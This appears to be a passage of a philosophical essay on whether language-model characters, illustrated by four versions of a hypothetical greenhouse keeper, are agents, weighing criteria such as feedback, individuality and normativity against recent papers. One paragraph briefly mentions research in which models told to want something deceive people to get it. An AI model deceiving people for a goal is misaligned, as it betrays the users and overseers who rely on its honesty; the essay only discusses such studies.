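| | Biologist's weights | Engineer's weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
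| Bacterium | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Version B | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Version D | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

With the same scores, the bacterium ranks first under the biologist's weights and last under the engineer's. Version D ranks above version B under both, and would under any weights unless planning received all the weight.

Even with equal weights, the averages depend on how we divide up the dimensions. If we split planning into short-term and long-term planning and give each the original planning score, the bacterium's average falls to 2.0 and version D's rises to 2.6, so they no longer tie. The averages also assume that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which nobody has shown. Dominance doesn't require that assumption, so it is the safer comparison, even though it leaves many pairs unranked.

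The table is also compatible with a threshold for agency, though people who accept every score in it could still choose different thresholds. Requiring at least 2 for self-maintenance would count only the bacterium as an agent, while requiring at least 2 for learning would count only the two keepers.

### Kinds of social agency

In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue that agency comes in kinds as well as degrees. A self-driving car may have a high level of agency on a motorway and a lower level in a crowded city. Yet it may have hardly any social agency, which is the capacity to act within social norms and relationships. For example, when an ambulance has to get through a narrow street, pedestrians in Lisbon may expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement, while pedestrians in San Francisco might find this alarming. The car may not know such customs, though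 human drivers usually do.

Symons and Abumusab object to accounts that set a single threshold for agency, especially one based on adult human psychology. Such accounts have trouble with infants and animals, and make it harder to assign responsibility for accidents. After a crash, investigators need to separate the car's decisions from the driver's. Anti-lock brakes, for instance, adjust the pressure on each wheel faster than a driver consciously could, so we should not blame the driver for those adjustments.

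The examples show why we should describe a system's capacities separately and in context, but they do not show that the car has some degree of agency. Investigators could establish what the software detected and what it did to the brakes while denying that it was an agent at all.

Symons and Abumusab also claim that chatbots meet the three conditions of the 2009 definition at the level of conversation. A chatbot is a distinguishable participant, it shapes the exchange according to its built-in constraints, and it follows social norms. One of their examples is Sparrow, a chatbot with 23 rules for ethical conversation. But this reading weakens the conditions considerably. The 2009 definition requires an individual to maintain itself, which a participant in a conversation need not do, and Sparrow's developers wrote its rules. Chatbots may well have social agency in this weaker sense, since they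 influence friendships, purchases and politics, but that would not make them agents as Barandiaran and colleagues define them.

### A threshold based on individual history

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) agree with Symons and Abumusab that most thresholds are too human-centred, but they want a better threshold rather than none. They start from the idea that some things are "up to" an agent. For example, whether a cat scratches the sofa can be up to the cat, but whether it sheds hair is not. Van Lier (2023) had already applied this idea to language models in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*.

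On their account, three factors always influence an agent's actions and goals: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its surroundings), and its external environment. The agent's actions and goals must in turn change these factors. A capuchin monkey, for example, wants food and learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. This skill extends its repertoire, and the monkey may then form a new goal of cracking open objects that it has never seen another monkey try to open.

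A bacterium, the standard example of an agent in the 2009 definition, does not meet van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's requirement. They write in a note that single-celled organisms regulate themselves, but that their reactions seem to depend on the dispositions of their kind rather than on individual experience.

Some language model characters come closer. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model controls each inhabitant. Each inhabitant starts with a paragraph about its personality, work and relationships. A program records what happens to it, retrieves the memories relevant to its situation and periodically has the model summarise them in statements such as "I like music". These memories influence its plans for the day, and its actions create new memories. When one inhabitant organised a Valentine's Day party, some of those she invited changed their plans.

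Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that these characters fit their account within the simulation and that one could make a case for calling them genuine agents there. The researchers who built Smallville had explicitly denied this. By contrast, Coscientist, a system that uses GPT-4 to run real chemistry experiments, acts on the physical world, but it starts afresh after each experiment and can use only four fixed modules. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the systems of the time were not agents, but that a system combining Smallville's kind of memory with an adaptable set of real tools could be.

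Version D of the keeper has some of this combination. Its notes and past readings give it a history, and it acts on a real greenhouse. Its only tools are a heater and a file, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also count learning to use an existing tool in a new way as adapting the repertoire. The keeper might learn to heat the greenhouse before a frost and then adopt the new goal of hardening the seedlings with cool nights. Version C also has a history, but its fixed target of 20 degrees leaves it much less room to develop its own goals.

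Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's main argument for a threshold is practical: we trust agents but only rely on machines, and we give agents responsibilities that we wouldn't give to a tool. This does not establish that agency has a sharp boundary. Many countries let people vote at 18, although people mature gradually. Trust also comes in degrees, as when parents lend a teenager the car only in daylight. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do allow for differences above their threshold. Bees can share some of what they have learned, such as where to find pollen, but their repertoire is much more limited than ours.

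### The symposium of May 2026

Speakers at the IVADO symposium on 22 May 2026 disagreed about whether current AI systems have any agency. According to Facal, Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, treated the three conditions from the 2009 definition as matters of degree. In her view, reinforcement learning systems have a rudimentary identity (her term for individuality), some influence on their environment and a rudimentary form of normativity. All three are limited because designers specify the system's goals, the boundary between it and its environment, and what it can do.

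Barandiaran applied the same conditions but, as in his work with Almendros, denied that current AI systems are agents. He proposed thinking of AI as intelligence without agency.

The two speakers could agree on every fact about how such a system works and still disagree about whether a boundary drawn by its designer gives it a little individuality or none. Barandiaran has the stronger position if individuality means what it meant in 2009, because the system contributes nothing to that boundary. The boundary would give the system some individuality only under a broader definition that just requires a system to be distinct from its surroundings.

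The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi also denied that language models are agents in any meaningful sense, but her reason was that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If she is right, they fall short of Sebo's intentional level but may still reach the minimal one. She thought the more immediate danger was that people would treat them as agents anyway.

Two other speakers favoured treating agency as a matter of degree. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, proposed indicators such as long-term planning and direct impact on the world, which resemble Dung's dimensions. The ethicist Dominic Martin argued that agency requires only representations, motivations and the capacity to act on them. He took this low threshold as a further reason to think of agency as graded. But a low threshold can still be sharp, in which case more systems would count as agents but none would be partial agents.

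### Can individuality and self-set norms have degrees?

Planning and learning clearly come in degrees, but it is less obvious that individuality does. A protocell that stops making its membrane soon falls apart, and for a short time we may not be able to say whether there is still a cell. This makes the boundary between cell and non-cell vague, but it does not show that one healthy cell can be more of an individual than another.

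Robustness, one possible scale, seems to measure something other than how much of an individual a system is. In the Game of Life, a glider can survive one step in about three times as many surroundings in its wedge shape as in its rocket shape. Every glider alternates between the two shapes, so if robustness measured individuality, a glider would become more of an individual and then less of one every few steps.

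We could instead measure how much of its own upkeep a system performs. If a program deleted ten lines from the description of the keeper in version D, and the keeper restored seven, its score would be 70%. This is more promising because it measures the system's own activity. However, a patient on dialysis depends on a machine for part of their upkeep and is no less an individual. An enactivist would probably say that the rest of the patient's body still sustains itself. The question would then be whether enough self-maintenance remains, which is again a threshold.

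A threshold for individuality would still allow development above it. Barandiaran traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, so he can accept large differences between agents while denying that language models have reached the first stage.

Norms allow for more gradation, and Barandiaran and colleagues accept that normativity can be stronger or weaker because success comes in degrees. But how well a system meets a norm is separate from how far the norm is its own. A keeper who holds the greenhouse at 19 degrees is closer to the target temperature than one who lets it fall to 15, but both may have been given that target by the same prompt.

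An experimenter could measure how far a keeper sets its own target by giving ten copies of version D the same description but a different crop each. If all ten still aim for 20 degrees after a season, the target comes from the description. If the targets have moved towards what each crop needs, the keepers' own experience has influenced them to some degree, and the experimenter can measure how much. An enactivist would still object that a keeper could learn its target entirely from experience and lose nothing by missing it.

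## Why the criteria disagree about the same character

A keeper with a learned target but no needs would satisfy a cybernetician but not an enactivist. The criteria disagree in similar ways about the four versions of the greenhouse keeper:

| | A: story | B: user reports and heats | C: sensor and heater | D: editable notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | No: nothing real to measure | Yes, if the user complies | Yes: restores 20 degrees | Yes: perhaps two loops |
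| Individuality | No: ends with the scene | No: user helps maintain it | No: description needs no upkeep | No: edits itself but needn't |
| Interactional asymmetry | Only within the story | Sometimes: can change the user's reporting | Unclear: depends on the model | Yes, if it edits regularly |
| Normativity | No: needs only described | No: target from the prompt | No: frost costs it nothing | No: can break its rules safely |
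| Markov blanket | Yes, for the network | Yes, for the network | Yes, for the network | Yes, in several places |
| Active inference | No: predictions never tested | Partly: learns only by asking | Yes, loosely: acts on the air | Yes, loosely: can also change its preference |

Individuality and normativity exclude all four versions of the keeper, and every version has a Markov blanket somewhere. Only the other three criteria distinguish between the versions, because they depend heavily on what surrounds the network, such as a user, a heater or a file of notes, and only these surroundings change from A to D.

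### The choices behind a verdict

Part of the disagreement comes from choices people make before they apply a criterion. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every verdict about agency depends on such choices. Working in reinforcement learning, they divide the 2009 definition into four conditions: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting one's behaviour to that goal. An observer has to make a choice about each condition, and the four choices together make up what they call a reference frame.

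The boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network and random number generator, or only the last few layers of the network. Whether something is the source of an action depends on which variables we include in a causal model. Goals are even less constrained, because we can find a goal that fits any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees behaves as if its goal were to output 20 degrees. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour have a related problem. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with whatever the system does, because it makes no action better than any other.

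Their point about adaptation applies to version C. The network's weights never change, so it computes the same function of its context every hour. If any change in output counts as adaptation, the keeper adapts whenever it turns up the heater in response to cooler air, but if only a change in the function counts, the keeper never adapts.

Abel and colleagues show that we need to make these choices, but their claim that the choices are arbitrary is harder to accept. Opening a window distinguishes a working thermostat from a broken one, whichever goals we find it useful to ascribe. Their argument about boundaries also concerns where an observer draws the boundary, while the 2009 definition requires a system to produce its own. A cell still makes its membrane even if a biologist studies the cell and its food as one system.

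The keeper has no boundary of this kind, so we have to choose one for it. Frame-dependence is therefore a bigger problem for characters than for cells.

### Where the conflicts come from

Many of the conflicts arise because the criteria apply to different bearers. The Markov blanket belongs to the network, individuality concerns the character, and the feedback loop in version C belongs to the network, program, sensor and heater together. Changing the bearer can even reverse the usual verdicts. Someone who treats the network as the bearer could say it meets the normativity condition, because training gave it the norm of predicting text well and it can fail to do so. The same person might deny that it meets the interactional asymmetry condition, because every chain of outputs begins with someone else's input.

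The criteria also disagree because some concern behaviour and others concern organisation. The feedback test uses only inputs and outputs, whereas judging individuality requires knowing what holds the system together. Biologists and philosophers have a similar dispute about organisms. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* compares constitutive accounts, which start from how an organism is organised, with dynamical accounts, which start from how it behaves.

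The criteria also differ on norms. A feedback test shows whether a target operates as a norm, while the normativity condition also concerns where the norm comes from. The target of 20 degrees in version C operates well as a norm, but it comes from the prompt.

Some verdicts change with the length of time we consider. If the keeper in version D makes no edits for an hour, it does nothing in that hour that the keeper in version C could not do. Over a season, its edits may change its target many times. A longer period can also weaken the case for agency. A few hours are enough to establish feedback in version C, but over several months the keeper's personality may fade while the heater keeps working.

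Finally, the environment may be the text or the world, which matters most for the story in version A.

### Two conflicts that disappear and one that remains

Choosing one environment for both criteria removes the conflict in version A between feedback and interactional asymmetry. In the table, the keeper lacks feedback because no real temperature is involved, but has some asymmetry within the story. The keeper fails both criteria if only real air counts as the environment, but could pass both if the environment is the story and a separate simulation calculates its temperatures. It could then respond to a simulated cold night by lighting the stove, and decide to check the thermometer more often.

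In version B, the Markov blanket and individuality criteria conflict because we apply them to different bearers. If we apply both to the keeper, the conflict disappears. Both verdicts are negative, since the transcript does not separate the keeper from other characters the network might voice. If we apply both to the network, the conflict remains, because the network has a blanket but does not maintain itself.

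The conflict between feedback and normativity in version C remains even if we hold everything else constant. Suppose the bearer is the whole arrangement of network, program, sensor and heater, the environment is the greenhouse air, the period is one winter, and the norm is 20 degrees. A cybernetician and an enactivist can agree that the arrangement restores this temperature after disturbances, and that it would lose nothing if it failed. The cybernetician says restoring the temperature is enough for the arrangement to have a purpose, while the enactivist says the purpose belongs to the people who use the greenhouse to grow tomatoes.

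We could remove this conflict by changing the normativity condition to require only that a norm operates. But this would turn the condition into a version of the feedback criterion, and the enactivist would have no reason to accept the change. More measurements in the greenhouse would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what agency requires.

### Do language model agents fail every criterion?

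Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, claim that these systems struggle to satisfy any criterion of agency. They have in mind networks with memory, tools or planning added, so versions C and D are simple examples. They do not go through the criteria one at a time. Instead, they argue that every agent must first meet four conditions of identity:

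- Identifiability: we can distinguish the agent from its surroundings and from other agents.
- Continuity: it remains the same agent during a session.
- Persistence: it remains the same agent from one session to the next.
- Consistency: its descriptions and actions do not contradict one another.

Perrier and Bennett argue that it is doubtful whether language models meet these conditions, because the models store nothing between calls, their outputs are partly random, small changes in wording can have large effects, and they interact with the world only through text. They argue that adding a memory does not solve the problem, because it only gives more context to an unchanged network.

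The table does not support Perrier and Bennett's claim in its general form. Versions C and D pass the feedback test, and none of the four features necessarily prevents this. If random sampling sets the heater too high, the next reading will show that the greenhouse is too warm, and the keeper can lower the setting. Correcting the temperature doesn't require a memory of earlier nights either, since a thermostat does it without one. Sensitivity to wording is more serious because a trivial change in the description might alter the target, but an experimenter can measure how often this happens. Perrier and Bennett concede that it is largely an empirical question how far these features undermine identity.

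Their argument works much better for individuality. Suppose the owner builds a second greenhouse and runs it with the same network and a copy of the keeper's notes. The feedback loops are easy to count, because there are two sensors and two heaters, but it is much harder to say whether there are two keepers. Perrier and Bennett raise this problem for agents that share a network and have overlapping memories, which could be separate agents or different views of one system. They also point out that a person persists however others describe them. The keeper depends on its description, so someone could end it by rewriting a paragraph.

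Perrier and Bennett are mainly concerned with reliability, and a keeper can satisfy a criterion without being reliable. If a keeper protects the plants on 97 nights out of 100, there is good evidence of feedback, but the owner may still lose the crop on one of the other three.

### Is agency a property of an individual at all?

All the criteria in the table treat agency as something a system has. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject this premise. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people ascribe agency to one another, and to some non-human things, in social interaction. On this view, treating something as an agent involves holding it accountable for what it does, and whether it is an agent can vary with the observer and the situation. They also object to speaking of degrees of agency, since this assumes that agency is a quantity inside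 a system.

One comparison covers six definitions of agency from AI research in the 1990s, including those of Russell and Norvig and of Franklin and Graesser. The points of comparison are three forms of flexibility (controlling behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react) and three forms of accountability (being open to praise or blame, having rights, and having duties). All six definitions include the first two forms of flexibility. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any accountability, because it allows that an agent that benefits from another's action may owe a favour in return.

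Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure, whether they consider it answerable, and whether they would give it a gift and expect one back. If frost killed the tomatoes in version C, the owner would probably blame whoever installed the system. If owners, insurers and courts began to hold keepers responsible instead, Timaite and Castelle could say that the keeper had become an agent, although nothing in the greenhouse had changed.

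This explains why two people can know all the same facts about a keeper and still treat it differently, a disagreement the table leaves out. It also gives us a reason to ask who benefits from calling something an agent. Timaite and Castelle worry that companies will use the word to shift blame to their products. This argument is weaker against the criteria for minimal agency, which do not require responsibility. Bacteria, for example, swam towards food long before people existed to ascribe agency to them, and nobody holds them accountable for it.

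Timaite and Castelle also criticise experiments in which researchers tell a model to want something and then study how it deceives people to get it. They think the instruction already treats the model as an agent. The greenhouse example is open to the same criticism because it describes the keeper as wanting 20 degrees. A disturbance test avoids most of this problem if the experimenter scores only the heater settings.

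### Adopting a single criterion

The simplest response to the disagreement is to pick one criterion and use it consistently. The best argument for this is that researchers who share a definition can build on one another's results and can't switch criteria after seeing an unwelcome verdict. The 2009 definition is a strong candidate because its three conditions come from a single kind of organisation. Fulda proposes that any such account should locate agency among the causes of what happens and make it indispensable to the explanation.

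However, choosing a criterion also means taking a side in the conflict over version C, because the 2009 definition requires a goal to be the system's own and the feedback criterion does not. Some accounts would make us take a position on much larger questions. The philosopher Helen Steward, whom Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss, holds that even the simplest animal agents could not exist in a fully determined world. If we adopted her view, we might have to settle whether the universe is deterministic before we could classify the keeper. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil avoid this problem by leaving aside the sense in which an agent is free.

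### Agency as a cluster of properties

Alternatively, agency may be a cluster of properties that often occur together, none of which is decisive. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, lists seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Each can be more or less developed, and different clusters may correspond to different types of agent. For example, a sponge larva cannot plan, but it can swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and switch itself on when there is enough dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we keep its limitations in mind.

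The best argument for this approach is that the capacities support one another. A system that represents its surroundings and has a goal can estimate which action will serve the goal. Acting on the estimate may show that it was wrong, which allows the system to learn. Chai and Railton call the seven capacities a connected "functional kind" for this reason. The cluster is therefore more than a list of things people happen to associate with the word "agent", and it can include borderline cases that remain unresolved.

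But the cluster may not belong to any single thing in the greenhouse. In version C, the network does the representing and predicting, the goal comes with the keeper's description, and the program's clock controls when anything happens. The forum post *Decomposing Agency* makes the related point that, in AI generally, a component can contain important aspects of agency without being an agent. If the capacities are spread over several things, finding all seven in the greenhouse would not show that the keeper has them. The choice of capacities also matters, because the seven leave out self-maintenance, which an enactivist would say is what makes the larva different from the vacuum cleaner.

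### Reporting the capacities instead

We could also stop asking whether the keeper is an agent and report only what it can do. Some biologists and philosophers want to do this even for organisms. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne argue that the current use of the concept in evolutionary biology is theoretically unsound and lacks empirical support. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all life risks implying that every organism has a hidden self-awareness. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball replies that they criticize a broad range of claims. He agrees that it would take strong evidence to show, for example, that physiological mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain agency, but someone can call a bacterium an agent without claiming this.

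The case for dropping the word "agent" is stronger for AI. A forum post, *Agency is not a natural kind*, compares agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it, as a convenient summary of other facts. The summary works well for humans, because those facts usually occur together, but it may mislead us about systems that have some of them without the others. The greenhouse keeper in version D is one such system, since it can revise its own target but has no needs. The owner would learn more from being told both facts than from being told that the keeper is an agent.

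In the discussion below the post, its author also recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule trying to kick them. The comparison was a useful way to make the workers careful, and it had no effect on how the uranium behaved. Descriptions of AI systems as goal-directed, however, can end up in training data and help make the systems behave that way. The concern is even more direct for characters, because a description is part of what produces them.

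Other commenters argued that agency is as legitimate a scientific category as many others in biology, and a natural one for organisms that sense and move. The best argument for keeping the word is that it connects findings that a list would leave separate. If we know that the keeper regulates the temperature for the sake of the plants, we can predict what it will do if the window breaks, the heater fails or someone harvests the tomatoes. Dropping the word might not end the dispute either, because people would still disagree about whether the list should include "pursues its own goal", which is not a neutral description like "restores 20 degrees after a disturbance".

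### Letting the question choose the criterion

The remaining option is to keep several criteria and use whichever one suits the question. An owner who wants to know whether the greenhouse will stay warm in a storm needs the feedback test. Someone investigating whether the keeper could have learned a secret needs to know what lies inside and outside its Markov blanket. Someone asking whether the keeper would be affected in a way that matters to it if the owner deleted its notes needs to consider individuality and normativity. These people can give different answers to "Is the keeper an agent?" without contradicting one another if each says which question they are answering.

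This pluralism fits the way researchers work. Van Lier proposes four strategies for defining artificial agency. One is to model how researchers actually use the term and compare that usage with its meaning under the other strategies. The comparison could show, for instance, that an engineer and an enactivist who both write about "agents" are studying different things.

One objection is that people can choose a question to get the answer they want. A company could call its keeper an agent when advertising it and a tool when the tomatoes freeze. If the company had to name the bearer, the environment and the period each time, the change would at least be easy to notice. A harder objection is that some questions do not determine a criterion. Suppose the owner asks whether the keeper in version D has any stake in keeping its notes. An enactivist will look for something that falls apart without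 the notes, while someone who thinks learned goals are enough will look at what the keeper has learned to protect. Both are answering the owner's question, but they disagree about which facts would answer it.
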